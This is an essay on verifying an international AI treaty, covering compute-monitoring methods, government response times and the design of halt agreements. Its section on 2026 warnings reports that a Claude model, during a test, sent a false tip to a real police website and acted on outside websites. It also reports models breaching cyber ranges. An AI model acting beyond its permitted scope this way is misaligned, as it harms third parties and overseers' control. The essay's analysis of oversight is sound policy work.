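Power use alone is weak evidence of how much computing took place. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates the most secret work an operator could do without contradicting the power readings. In the worst case, on Nvidia A100 chips, it was 116% of the machine's declared capacity, so the readings ruled out nothing. When inspectors could also re-run the declared work, the figure fell to about 6% under the tightest restrictions on the operator. For a country with ten million declared chips, that would equal the capacity of about 590,000 chips, more than the whole covert project in the AI Futures Project's scenario.

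Sensors do better at distinguishing training from other work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe around the supply cable of a single Nvidia H200. He recorded the current during permitted activity, such as answering prompts or standing idle, then flagged anything that looked different, so the method needs no examples of cheating. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training, whether the training was ordinary or disguised in one of five ways. In a separate test of continuous monitoring, he hid 188 bursts of training among declared inference, and the monitor caught all of them with a median delay of three seconds.

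It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but at that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to combine readings from many chips before investigating anything.

The method also depends on an honest reference recording. When Kimpson included training in the recording, the monitor could later miss hidden training with no sign of a fault. Inspectors can catch some, but not all, of these failures by running known training as a test. The experiment used one chip and a very small model, and the simulated cheat didn't adapt to the detector.

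Kimpson cites two other 2026 studies, by Gargiulo and Kulp and by Rahman and Tajdari, that trained classifiers on labelled examples of different kinds of work. The classifiers in both studies were right at least 97% of the time in ordinary tests. But detection fell sharply against some disguises that were not in the training data, in one case to 43%. A government that wanted to cheat would look for such disguises, so sensors need much more adversarial testing before a treaty can depend on them.

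### Monitoring and limiting networks

Because training needs much faster links between chips than inference does, MIRI's report suggests dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and only slow links to the outside. The groups could still serve users but couldn't efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors would need physical access and minor changes to existing equipment, but they wouldn't see any code.

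A group of 128 H100s could still do about 1.6×10²⁴ FLOP in a year, five times the compute used to train GPT-3. Nearly 600 such groups would have to work together for a year over the slow links to match GPT-6 Astra's training run. Better methods for distributed training would make that easier, so the parties would have to tighten the limit over time.

A network tap provides more information because it records the data passing between chips, which inspectors can compare with the declared work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a schematic design for one, the Secure Gateway Device, which captures traffic so that it can be checked later in a way both sides can trust. The traffic may include model weights and training data, so each side would have to vet the device and control where the recordings go. Nobody has yet shown how to confirm from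 the recordings that a cluster ran only the declared job. The strongest versions of the tap also need redesigned hardware next to the chips.

### Secure chips and mathematical proofs

A chip could also keep a protected record of its own work. Some AI chips already have relevant features, such as checks that allow only approved software to start. Built-in security could eventually allow less undetected work than other monitoring methods, but each government would have to trust that the designer and manufacturer had not built in a way around it. Chips with weaker security might need replacing.

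If all new chips had the necessary features, replacement might not take long. If the world's stock of AI compute kept growing 3.3-fold a year, today's chips would make up only 9% of it in two years. But a treaty that halted chip production would leave inspectors with the old chips.

Existing chips could instead get a secure companion processor, an approach known as FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee). The processor could control which other chips the chip connects to or save copies of its memory for checking, and a sealed enclosure could destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. MIRI's report estimates that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to chips already in use.

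Cryptographic proofs can replace some of the trust in hardware. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a system that lets a company commit to a particular model and then prove that each response came from it. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development. The proofs don't show what else the same chips are doing, so inspectors would still need to account for the rest of the chip time.

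Tools like this suit a treaty that bans training but lets approved models keep running. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, notes that the AI Futures Project recommends starting with such a ban and adding verified training later, since limits on training are harder to check than a complete ban. Lui supports work on verifying inference but warns against relying on it almost entirely. One reason for caution is that people can use an approved model's answers as training data elsewhere.

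### Six layers, with people as the last

No single method is good enough against a determined state. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, proposes six layers of verification that are largely independent of one another:

| Layer | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The most detailed record of what each chip does | Suppliers or attackers may have compromised the chip |
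| Network taps | A separate record of the data that chips exchange | Needs new devices that both sides trust |
| Analogue sensors, with re-running of samples | A physical check on the declared total | Leaves a margin for hidden work and needs trusted data centres |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports of false logs or secret sites | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between different people's accounts | Some people lie well |
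| National intelligence | Evidence collected without the other state's consent | Other countries can't easily check it |

If a state tampers with its chips' own records, those records may not match the network traffic. If it also falsifies the traffic data, the chips may use more power than the declared work requires. But sensors and network taps can't monitor a chip that inspectors don't know about. For undeclared sites, a treaty body has to rely on supply records, intelligence and people.

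Adding independent layers of monitoring raises the chance of catching a cheat. In the earlier example of a high ceiling on AI capabilities, inspectors needed a 91% chance of catching a cheat in time. One method with a 10% chance of success each month has only a 41% chance of succeeding within five months. Three such methods have a 79% chance, and six have a 96% chance. In practice the layers would sometimes fail together, because the same government may run the data centre, employ the staff and control the chip factory.

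The human layers of monitoring need no new technology, and they work better when more people know about a covert project. Suppose each person who knows has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year. With 500 such people, the chance that at least one reports it is 92%, while with 50 it is 22%. The 0.5% is invented, and the calculation assumes that people decide independently, which they don't, but it shows why a smaller project is less likely to be reported.

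A state can also punish informants or select staff for loyalty, so the RAND paper considers how a programme could protect whistleblowers from their own governments. It recommends narrow, non-public reporting channels, which would also limit how many unrelated secrets come out.

### What engineers had built by late 2026

The field is small. Perrigo (2026), in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, describes "a small group of engineers" working on the technology. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a recap by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers attended a meeting in May on secure computing, proofs, re-running and sensors.

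Most of the results date from the second half of the year and are still far from a working inspection system. The Secure Gateway Device was a schematic in June. The calculation of how much work can be hidden from power readings came out in October, and FlashProve followed on 2 November. The test on 24 November used one H200 in a test setup at Amodo Design, an engineering company. Nvidia's location tool covers 100,000 chips, about 0.5% of the 20.2 million in Epoch AI's count.

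In August, IFP proposed a US programme to speed this up. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, would lead a consortium with industry to build prototypes and set up shared hardware for testing them. The consortium would also run prize competitions with philanthropic money and coordinate building one fully verifiable data centre. Two government research funders, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, would start their own programmes, and intelligence agencies would develop ways to monitor compute without the other side's cooperation.

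IFP wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year for all its work, including tasks unrelated to verification. That is the price of about 2,100 H100s at $40,000 each, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle to verification. Building trust may take longer than building the devices, because China would have little reason to accept equipment that American agencies had designed alone. This is one argument for IFP's suggestion that the two governments prepare verification measures together.

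### What would be ready before a takeoff

The table sorts the methods by how soon a treaty body could use them. MIRI has published estimates for inspections and FlexHEG, but much of the rest is a judgement based on the state of the prototypes.

| Ready within | Methods |
|---|---|
| Weeks | Sales records, first inspections and cameras, satellite images, intelligence, interviews, whistleblower programmes, shutting down chips |
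| A year | A full count of declared chips, location checks against smugglers, limits on network speed, complete logs of chip time, trials of power sensors |
| Several years | Trusted data centres for re-running work, network taps, sensors tested against state-level cheating, FlexHEG devices on most chips, new chips secure against governments |

According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a news summary, the plan's verification technology would take one to two years to develop. A full programme started now would finish between the end of 2027 and the end of 2028. The AI Futures Project expects AI to take over AI research during 2027. If those dates are right, the first treaty would have to rely on the first row of the table and parts of the second.

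The remaining option in that case is crude but fairly reliable. David (in Somerville) (2026), who has surveyed the field but is not an expert, concludes in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that a pause today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Inspectors can verify a shutdown without learning anything about models or code, because a site that is off draws almost no power. Koopmanschap and Barten also treat a shutdown as the dependable last resort, since an operator can cut the electricity to a whole building from one point.

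Shutting down chips to stop training also stops everything else they do, such as serving users, which took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. A ban on training could leave that half running if verification were good, but would otherwise shut down all of it, making the ban much harder for governments to agree to or keep in place. Better verification tools would therefore make an early treaty more likely as well as safer.

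A fast takeoff also changes which monitoring tools are worth having. If breakout time falls to four to six months and governments take three months to respond, as in Gan's example, inspectors have one to three months to notice a breach. Even a thorough audit every six months would often come too late, while cameras, network limits and power sensors work continuously.

### When evasion improves faster than detection

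Nuclear inspectors face a similar race. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, built a model in which AI and other technologies make it easier to hide a weapons programme. Their central quantity is the difference between a cheat's ability to evade detection, *P*, and the world's ability to detect, *D*:

*advantage of the cheat at time t = P(t) − D(t)*

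Detection starts at 50 and evasion at 20. Commercial technology then drives evasion up an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120. Detection improves in steps, because governments have tended to upgrade it after a crisis. For instance, the International Atomic Energy Agency gained broader inspection rights after the 1991 discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme, which inspectors had largely missed.

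Allison and Herzog compared ordinary upgrades to detection (two steps, of 5 and 4 points) with a large early investment (12, 10 and 10 points, in years one, three and six). The table gives the chance of at least one undetected attempt to build a weapon within ten years:

| Initial doubling time of evasion technology | Ordinary upgrades | Large early investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 16% | Under 1% |
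| 25 months | 23% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% |

The investment nearly eliminates the risk when evasion improves slowly but barely reduces it when evasion improves fast. By the model's equations, if evasion doubles every seven months, it overtakes detection after about 13 months with ordinary upgrades and 17 months with the large investment, a delay of only four months. In another version of the model, where more states try to cheat once evasion is far ahead, the risk in the fastest case rises to 76%, and the investment reduces it only to 59%.

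AI looks close to the fastest case. If software efficiency triples every year, the compute needed for a given capability halves about every seven and a half months. But the two rates measure different things, and Allison and Herzog chose their values to explore possibilities, not to forecast. They set the ceiling for evasion at 120, while detection never rises above 82 even with the large investment, so evasion exceeds detection in any run that lasts long enough, whatever its speed.

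The comparison best fits the search for hidden data centres, because the sites get smaller as algorithms improve. In this respect AI is harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, since the amount of uranium or plutonium a bomb needs doesn't fall threefold a year. The comparison fits declared chips less well, because inspectors can monitor each one however little compute a dangerous run needs. Ten years of software progress also wouldn't make it harder to check that a data centre is switched off.

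Allison and Herzog conclude that when evasion improves this fast, governments gain more by restricting the technology that enables it, or by reducing the motive to cheat, than by buying better detectors. For AI, that would mean slowing research on algorithms as well as counting chips. They also find that when evasion improves quickly, bringing an upgrade forward by two years reduces risk more than doubling the upgrade's size does. That favours fitting simple sensors and network limits to declared chips now, and replacing them as better ones arrive.

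## Measuring how quickly states act after a warning

Better detection helps only if governments act on what inspectors find. Gan's example assumes three months for this, but past warnings give a better idea of how long states take to act.

A response can have up to five stages. Officials must recognise the signal and agree on what it means. If no existing treaty or law is suitable, they must negotiate a treaty and ratify it with whatever approval each country's law requires. They must then enforce the treaty or law.

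### Three agreements that followed an alarm

The table shows how long each stage took in three cases, up to the day the agreement came into force.

| Stage | Missile crisis and test ban | Chernobyl and the notification convention | Ozone hole and the Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising the signal | 1 day | 2 days | 11 years from the first warning to the discovery of the hole |
| Agreeing what it means and opening the way to talks | 9 months | 3 weeks | None, because states had already authorised talks |
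| Negotiating | 10 days | 4 months | 28 months |
| Ratifying | 11 weeks | 1 month | 15 months |
| Total | 12 months | 6 months | 43 months from the hole, over 14 years from the first warning |

On 14 October 1962, an American spy plane photographed missile sites in Cuba. By the next afternoon, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, analysts had concluded that the missiles were Soviet. President Kennedy took the first action on 22 October, eight days after the flight, when he ordered a naval blockade. The crisis was settled on 28 October, fourteen days after the flight, when the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that he would remove the missiles. The US State Department's *The Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962* notes that the White House and the Kremlin handled most of the crisis themselves, with little input from the bureaucracies that normally make foreign policy.

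A treaty took much longer. Diplomats had been discussing a nuclear test ban since May 1955, and although the crisis was not about testing, both leaders ended it by calling for progress on arms control. The talks stayed deadlocked until July 1963, when Khrushchev offered a ban that needed no inspections. Negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July and finished on 25 July.

The talks were quick because most of the text already existed. According to the US State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, the Soviets accepted, with two exceptions, a draft that the Americans and British had written in August 1962, before the crisis. The Americans gave up a clause that allowed peaceful explosions, and the Soviets accepted one on withdrawal. The Soviets also stopped insisting on a non-aggression pact, and the Americans stopped insisting on limits on the spread of nuclear weapons. Kennedy's officials were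 sounding out senators before the talks ended, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

Fear of another crisis was not the only motive. Averell Harriman, who led the American delegation, guessed in a telegram (reproduced in the US State Department's *Editorial Note*) that Khrushchev wanted to use the treaty to isolate China.

The Chernobyl response was the fastest of the three. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government admitted it two days later, after Swedish monitors had detected the radiation. On 21 May the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) called for two conventions, one on reporting nuclear accidents and one on helping the countries affected. The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) records that experts from 62 countries drafted both in under four weeks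 that summer. States adopted them on 26 September, and the convention on reporting accidents came into force on 27 October.

Here too, much of the work predated the alarm. Watanabe, in *Multilateral conventions*, traces the drafts to guidelines that the IAEA issued in 1984 and 1985, and to model agreements it circulated in 1967. The convention also needed the consent of only three states, and took effect 30 days after the third consented. It required little of states, which must tell their neighbours when and where an accident happened and what radiation might cross the border, but don't have to change or close any reactors.

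The IAEA's other conventions show how unusual this was. States adopted one on liability for nuclear damage in 1963, and it came into force in 1977. In 1975 they recognised the need for another, on protecting nuclear material from theft. It required governments to treat certain listed acts as serious crimes, and it came into force in 1987.

In 1974, two chemists published a paper warning that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers disputed the science for years. In March 1985, 28 countries signed the Vienna Convention. It set no binding limits, but it gave the UN's environment programme the power to start negotiating them, as Earth Magazine's *Benchmarks* explains. Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Because of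 the convention, states could start negotiating at once, and they adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987.

States acted on ozone depletion before everyone agreed on what the warning meant. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, accepted international limits in 1986. In 1987 it was still telling the US Congress that ozone depletion was not an imminent crisis, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, reports that DuPont had spent about $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s, and that many observers thought it hoped to capture the market for them. AI companies have no obvious substitute to sell if they stop building more capable models.

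Falkner calls the 1987 Montreal Protocol partial and in many ways unsatisfactory. States tightened it repeatedly in the following years. According to UNEP's *Ozone Timeline*, they adopted a provisional procedure for dealing with violations only in 1990, the year after the protocol came into force, and finished phasing out CFCs in 2010.

All three agreements were therefore quick by only one measure. Each followed years of preparation, and each postponed or dropped the most burdensome demands. All three negotiations also succeeded, and including failed ones would make the average much longer, so these times are closer to a best case than to a forecast.

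Gan's three months roughly match the 87 days from the start of the Moscow talks to the test ban's entry into force, but those 87 days leave out the nine months between the crisis and the talks, and the years spent on the text. If breakout time falls to four to six months, as it could after full automation, even a treaty made as fast as the Chernobyl convention would probably come too late. Three months is a reasonable allowance only for states that already have an agreement and know what they will do when someone breaks it. Those states might act much faster, as Kennedy did with the blockade.

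### How a dispute over inspections shaped the test ban

Before 1963, the United States wanted to ban all nuclear tests. Seismographs couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so American negotiators asked for the right to inspect the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet government regarded inspections as a cover for spying.

| Date | Inspections a year the US wanted | Inspections a year the Soviet Union would accept |
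|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | 0 |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | 7 | 0 |

These numbers come mainly from Time's *Test Ban Chronology* and Kennedy's December 1962 letter to Khrushchev. By then the gap was small enough for a misunderstanding to matter. Khrushchev believed the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had offered two to four inspections, while Dean insisted he had said eight to ten. The conversations had been informal, with no interpreter present.

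Some technical disagreements were narrowing. In his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), Kennedy offered to accept precautions against spying while inspectors travelled. The Soviets had proposed three unmanned seismic stations on their territory, and Khrushchev agreed to move two of them when Kennedy objected to their locations. But neither side would compromise enough on the number of inspection visits. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that no technical expert had produced either side's number. Each was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government could tolerate.

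So the negotiators banned the tests that each side could detect without entering the other's territory. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*, the United States said at the time that it could detect explosions in the air or the ocean from outside Soviet borders, but that underground tests below five kilotons could go undetected. The treaty prohibits tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It allows underground tests unless their radioactive debris spreads beyond the country's borders, where neighbours could also detect it.

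The ban greatly reduced fallout, but it did little to slow the arms race. *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003) describes how testing moved underground and continued for three more decades. Kennedy had won the support of his military chiefs by promising an extensive underground programme. With the most visible tests gone, public pressure for a full ban faded. States didn't complete a comprehensive treaty until 1996, and it has never come into force.

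An AI treaty without inspections would probably have a similar gap, because outsiders can't see small clusters, research on algorithms or what a known data centre is running. A ban on very large sites would push effort towards this hidden work. That would be worse than the shift to underground testing, because better algorithms reduce the number of chips a state has to hide, while underground tests didn't make an explosion in the atmosphere any easier to hide.

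Progress in AI may also make it harder for states to agree on inspections. Daley warns that better analysis helps inspectors detect violations, but also helps them infer secrets from whatever else they see. A state might therefore allow fewer visits as its rival's AI improves, even if inspectors catch more cheating on each visit.

### Warnings and responses in 2026

Most AI warnings in 2026 came from the companies that build AI. On 28 July, more than 1,100 of their employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development. In September, Amodei called for a slowdown. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the call. The call was public by 14 September, when the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means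 for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) assessed the leaders' commitments.

Other warnings came from the models' own actions. In July, during one of Anthropic's tests, a Claude model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a real police website in Philadelphia (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). The site marked the tip as spam. Detecting and reporting the incident took two months, which the police called unacceptable. On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on several outside websites. American analysts took a day to recognise the missiles in Cuba from photographs, but an AI agent's actions leave no such obvious evidence, and here only the developer was in a position to look for it.

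Cyber tests gave the clearest measurements. In April, a model first broke through the UK AI Security Institute's small, weakly defended test network. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026), published on 1 December, found that two OpenAI models could compromise its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed. A setup error gave the models some extra access, and they faced no active defenders. Even so, AI went from passing the easier test to passing the hardest one in under eight months, about the time between the missile crisis and the Moscow talks.

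Governments responded within weeks or months, but mostly with statements. Each lag below is the time between a related warning and the response, though the warning may not have caused the response.

| Response | Date | Lag | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China channel for AI incidents | 26 September | 60 days after the employees' letter, about two weeks after the slowdown call | Joint commitment, with no limits on AI |
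| US bill to ban superintelligence | September | 5 to 9 weeks after the letter | Not law |
| EU questions to OpenAI and Anthropic | By mid-October | About a week after Anthropic's disclosure | Inquiry |
| UN decision to draft rules on autonomous weapons | 21 November | 13 years after discussions began | Mandate to write a text |
| UK proposal for a "Manchester Compact" | 30 November | 11 weeks after the slowdown call | Proposal |
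| EU formal investigations | Possibly December | About two months after the disclosure | Could lead to binding penalties |

At a three-day summit in Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up an AI safety channel. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) says that fears of catastrophe had already put AI at the top of the agenda, so the warnings probably had some effect. Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two sides also scheduled an AI dialogue for November, but that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence".

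The incident channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis, and the duty to report in the convention adopted after Chernobyl. States can reach agreements like these quickly because they require little of them and don't restrict their activities. Such agreements can still shorten a later response, since officials who have talked regularly will need less time to establish what has happened.

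Of these governments, only the EU could quickly penalize a company after a warning. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) describes the questions the EU sent about how the companies contain and test their models. Reuters (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month. The European Commission could act this quickly because on 2 August the EU's AI Act had given it powers to evaluate models and fine their developers. Some lawyers doubt that those powers cover tests done for research, so even a law already in force may allow delays.

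American states have also passed binding laws, though these take longer to take effect. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes a law, signed in July, that will require annual independent audits of large developers starting in 2028. In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the superintelligence bill in September.

The British and UN efforts are the furthest from completion. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI, and will pursue the compact during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. On autonomous weapons, The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to write a text and governments haven't decided whether it will be binding. If the experts finish on time, states will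 have taken 15 years to produce a draft.

By early December, no government had accepted a binding international limit on frontier AI as a result of these warnings. The United States and China had taken two months to agree to hold talks, roughly the stage the IAEA's board reached 25 days after Chernobyl. It is encouraging that they agreed without a disaster, but they hadn't agreed that the talks should lead to limits.

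### Does a slower takeoff help governments?

A slower takeoff gives governments more time, and probably more warnings. Suppose AI would reach a dangerous level in five years at the recent pace of progress. If each response took six months, as it did after Chernobyl, states could respond ten times in succession before then, but only once if progress were ten times faster.

*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, an online essay, sets out the best case for OpenAI's strategy, though its two writers don't fully accept that case. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) The essay argues that a month during the takeoff is worth more than a month before it. Regulators tend to react to what they can see, so they do their most useful work once powerful systems exist. If a test then revealed a dangerous ability, the leading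 developers could slow down together before anyone released something worse.

They admit that a slow takeoff also lets more competitors catch up, and that all of them may have to agree. They thought an early start would limit this problem because the frontier developers were then all Western. That is much less reassuring now that Chinese companies are so close behind.

The public and its leaders may also take warnings less seriously if each new model alarms experts and no catastrophe follows. Each step can look like a small addition to a risk that everyone has already accepted. A sudden jump in capability would be harder to ignore. While only one or two countries had the technology, a few people might be able to reach an agreement, as Kennedy and Khrushchev did.

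The only warning of a fast takeoff could be hard to interpret. Even with Anthropic's internal data, METR could only estimate the acceleration at the company to within a wide range. Leaders would have to decide within weeks whether to act on such an estimate, and one might suspect the other of exaggerating it to secure a pause.

The table compares these effects using invented numbers. It assumes that an agreement needs every state's consent and that the states decide independently. In the last row, the chance that they all agree halves after each warning they ignore.

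| Takeoff | Chances to act | States that must agree | Each state's chance of agreeing | Chance of an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, with a clear signal | 1 | 2 | 80% | 64% |
| Fast, with an ambiguous signal | 1 | 2 | 50% | 25% |
| Slow | 10 | 10 | 80% | 68% |
| Slow, with habituation | 10 | 10 | 80% at first | 20% |

Ten chances make up for the larger number of states only if the later warnings still have an effect. The table also favors the slow takeoff in one way, because a state with a lasting reason to refuse would refuse after every warning.

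History gives some support both to the view that sudden shocks speed up agreement and to the view that states need time to prepare. The Cuban missile crisis and the Chernobyl accident led to treaties within a year, while states took 13 years from the first ozone warning to adopt the Montreal Protocol. But diplomats had written the texts in the quieter years before each shock, and without that work they would have had nothing ready to sign. On balance, a slower takeoff seems better for governments, but its advantage shrinks quickly if they spend the time waiting for certainty instead of preparing.

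One commenter on the essay objects that governments may not be able to choose the takeoff speed, because it depends mostly on the technology. Another argues that a pause before the takeoff makes the takeoff faster, because chips keep improving while developers wait. This commenter roughly guesses that a six-month delay now would shorten the takeoff by three months. If so, the pause does more harm than good when a month during the takeoff is worth more than two months before it. A third commenter thinks that, for safety research, a month during the takeoff is worth about ten months before it. These figures are guesses, and the takeoff would shorten by less if the pause also stopped chip production.

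### Agreeing triggers in advance

Governments could save time by agreeing on triggers before a warning comes. A trigger is an event or measurement that obliges the parties to take a particular step. Nine of the twelve months between the missile crisis and the test ban passed before the decisive talks opened. With a trigger in place, governments would do most of their arguing before the warning, when delay does less harm.

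Parts of the older agreements worked this way. The Vienna Convention authorised negotiations in case the science later justified them. The Chernobyl convention lists the kinds of facility it covers and the facts a state must report, so its members don't have to debate whether to report a reactor accident. It also requires each party to name a contact who can be reached at any hour.

Daley imagines an arrangement in which the United States and China declare every AI training run above a set size. A joint technical body would compare the declarations with records of chip use, and the two governments would agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and what follows from it. The same method could cover dangers that arise without any cheating. For example, if a model passed a specified cyber test, its developer might have to tell both governments within days, and a joint panel might have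 a month to decide whether training should stop. If the parties also agreed that training would stop unless the panel objected, a deadlock would no longer let the developer continue training.

Such a rule could let governments respond to a clear result in about five weeks, with a few days to report it and a month to review it before a shutdown. That would fit within a four-month breakout time and leave more than two months for detection. Without the rule, governments would first have to argue about what the test meant.

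Triggers also have weaknesses. They work only after somebody notices the event, and the false police tip went undetected and unreported for two months. Developers would have a reason to avoid tests that could set off a trigger, or to train models that stay just below the threshold. A list of triggers written in advance will also miss dangers that nobody foresaw, so the parties would still need a way to call an emergency meeting.

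People can also dispute whether a threshold has been crossed, as Anthropic and Cotra already do over the company's threshold for faster AI progress. Two rival governments would argue much harder over a threshold that could halt their leading companies. The best triggers are therefore events that both sides can check for themselves, such as a test result that each can reproduce. The exact level will still be a political choice, like the number of inspections in 1963, but negotiators can make it before either side knows whose model will reach that level first.

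Even then, both governments have to want the warning. Daley thinks they will if neither expects a small lead to last. A state that expected a permanent advantage from being first would lose by warning its rival, so triggers will be easiest to agree on while the leaders still doubt that anyone can win outright.

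## Choosing a treaty to fit the circumstances

Governments that agree on a trigger must also agree on what they will do when it is met. Published designs range from a worldwide halt in AI training to a hotline between governments. A design that suits a slow takeoff in enormous data centres may be useless if takeoff is fast and needs only a few racks of chips.

| Design | Speed it assumes | Height it assumes | Compute it assumes |
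|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's halt | Possibly very fast once AI automates AI research, so states must stop before then | High enough for AI to destroy humanity | Thousands of chips for dangerous training |
| Plan A | Fast without a deal, but slow for a covert project | Far above human level | Very large, with most progress from bigger training runs |
| Notification and shared testing | Slow enough to negotiate limits later | Low enough for governments to recover from a late response | Large enough for developers to know which runs to report |
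| Reliance on a national lead | Slow enough for the lead to cover the necessary safety work | High enough for a lead to be worth having | Large enough to keep rivals few |

The halt proposal and Plan A state most of their assumptions. The other two rows are inferred from what each approach would need to work.

### A halt on progress towards superintelligence

The strictest design is the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues wrote at MIRI. They define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and every party would promise to prevent anyone from building it. Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so the draft limits training by compute:

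| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it in writing, and it may use only methods on an approved list |
| Over 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Over 10²³ FLOP to modify an existing model | Banned |

The limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is far below today's frontier. GPT-6 Astra's training took about 940 times as much. Scher and colleagues chose the limit in 2025 because they didn't expect AI trained below it with the algorithms then in use to be dangerous, and because it left a margin for better algorithms. The limit was about a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, a strong open-weight model of the time. If software efficiency has tripled every year since then, a training run at the limit would now produce a model a little better than DeepSeek-V3. People could keep using the stronger models that already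 exist.

The rules on hardware would apply to any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each state would have 120 days to find these clusters, register them and bring them into declared facilities. Large data centres could stay where they are, while owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger facility and use them remotely. States would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Factories could keep making AI chips under supervision. If inspectors couldn't check what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

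Scher and colleagues chose a threshold of 16 chips to match the training limits. Under favourable conditions, 16 H100s would take about a week to do 10²² FLOP and two years to do 10²⁴. Two years is too slow to be much use to a cheat, but the same chips would reach 10²³ FLOP, the limit on modifying existing models, in only 73 days. Anyone with a small, unregistered cluster could therefore break that limit, and open-weight models have become much better starting material since 2025. The draft allows for a lower threshold, such as eight chips, but Scher and colleagues expect that even clusters of 100 may be difficult to find.

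An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would run the agreement by consensus. The head of its technical body could tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, but only for 30 days, after which either country could veto the change. Consensus makes the agreement hard to weaken, but it also makes the limits hard to tighten. They would have to fall by two-thirds a year just to offset a threefold yearly gain in software efficiency.

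The same rule weakens inspections. A state would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours of the council's order, but both countries must agree to the order, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version that accompanied the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, let a council of 15 countries order inspections by majority vote. Scher and colleagues argue that an agreement can adapt faster when fewer countries have to approve changes. In their version, each power also runs its own intelligence effort and receives everything the technical body collects. Refusing an inspection would make the other side suspicious, but the refusal wouldn't reveal what was at the site.

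### The ban on research

Limits on chips would not stay effective for long if algorithms kept improving. Scher and colleagues distinguish steady gains in algorithmic efficiency, which are threefold a year, from sudden jumps. The transformer, the network design behind current language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of steady progress. A jump like that could come with little warning, and a different approach to AI might need few specialised chips.

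The agreement would therefore ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also ban work on better AI chips and on ways to train outside monitored sites. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, could continue.

This is the hardest part of the agreement to verify. Scher and colleagues concede that a project to develop a new kind of AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers, so their proposal relies mainly on monitoring people. They estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential to frontier work. Officials could interview these researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Inspectors who approve medium-sized training runs would also notice if a developer used an unfamiliar method.

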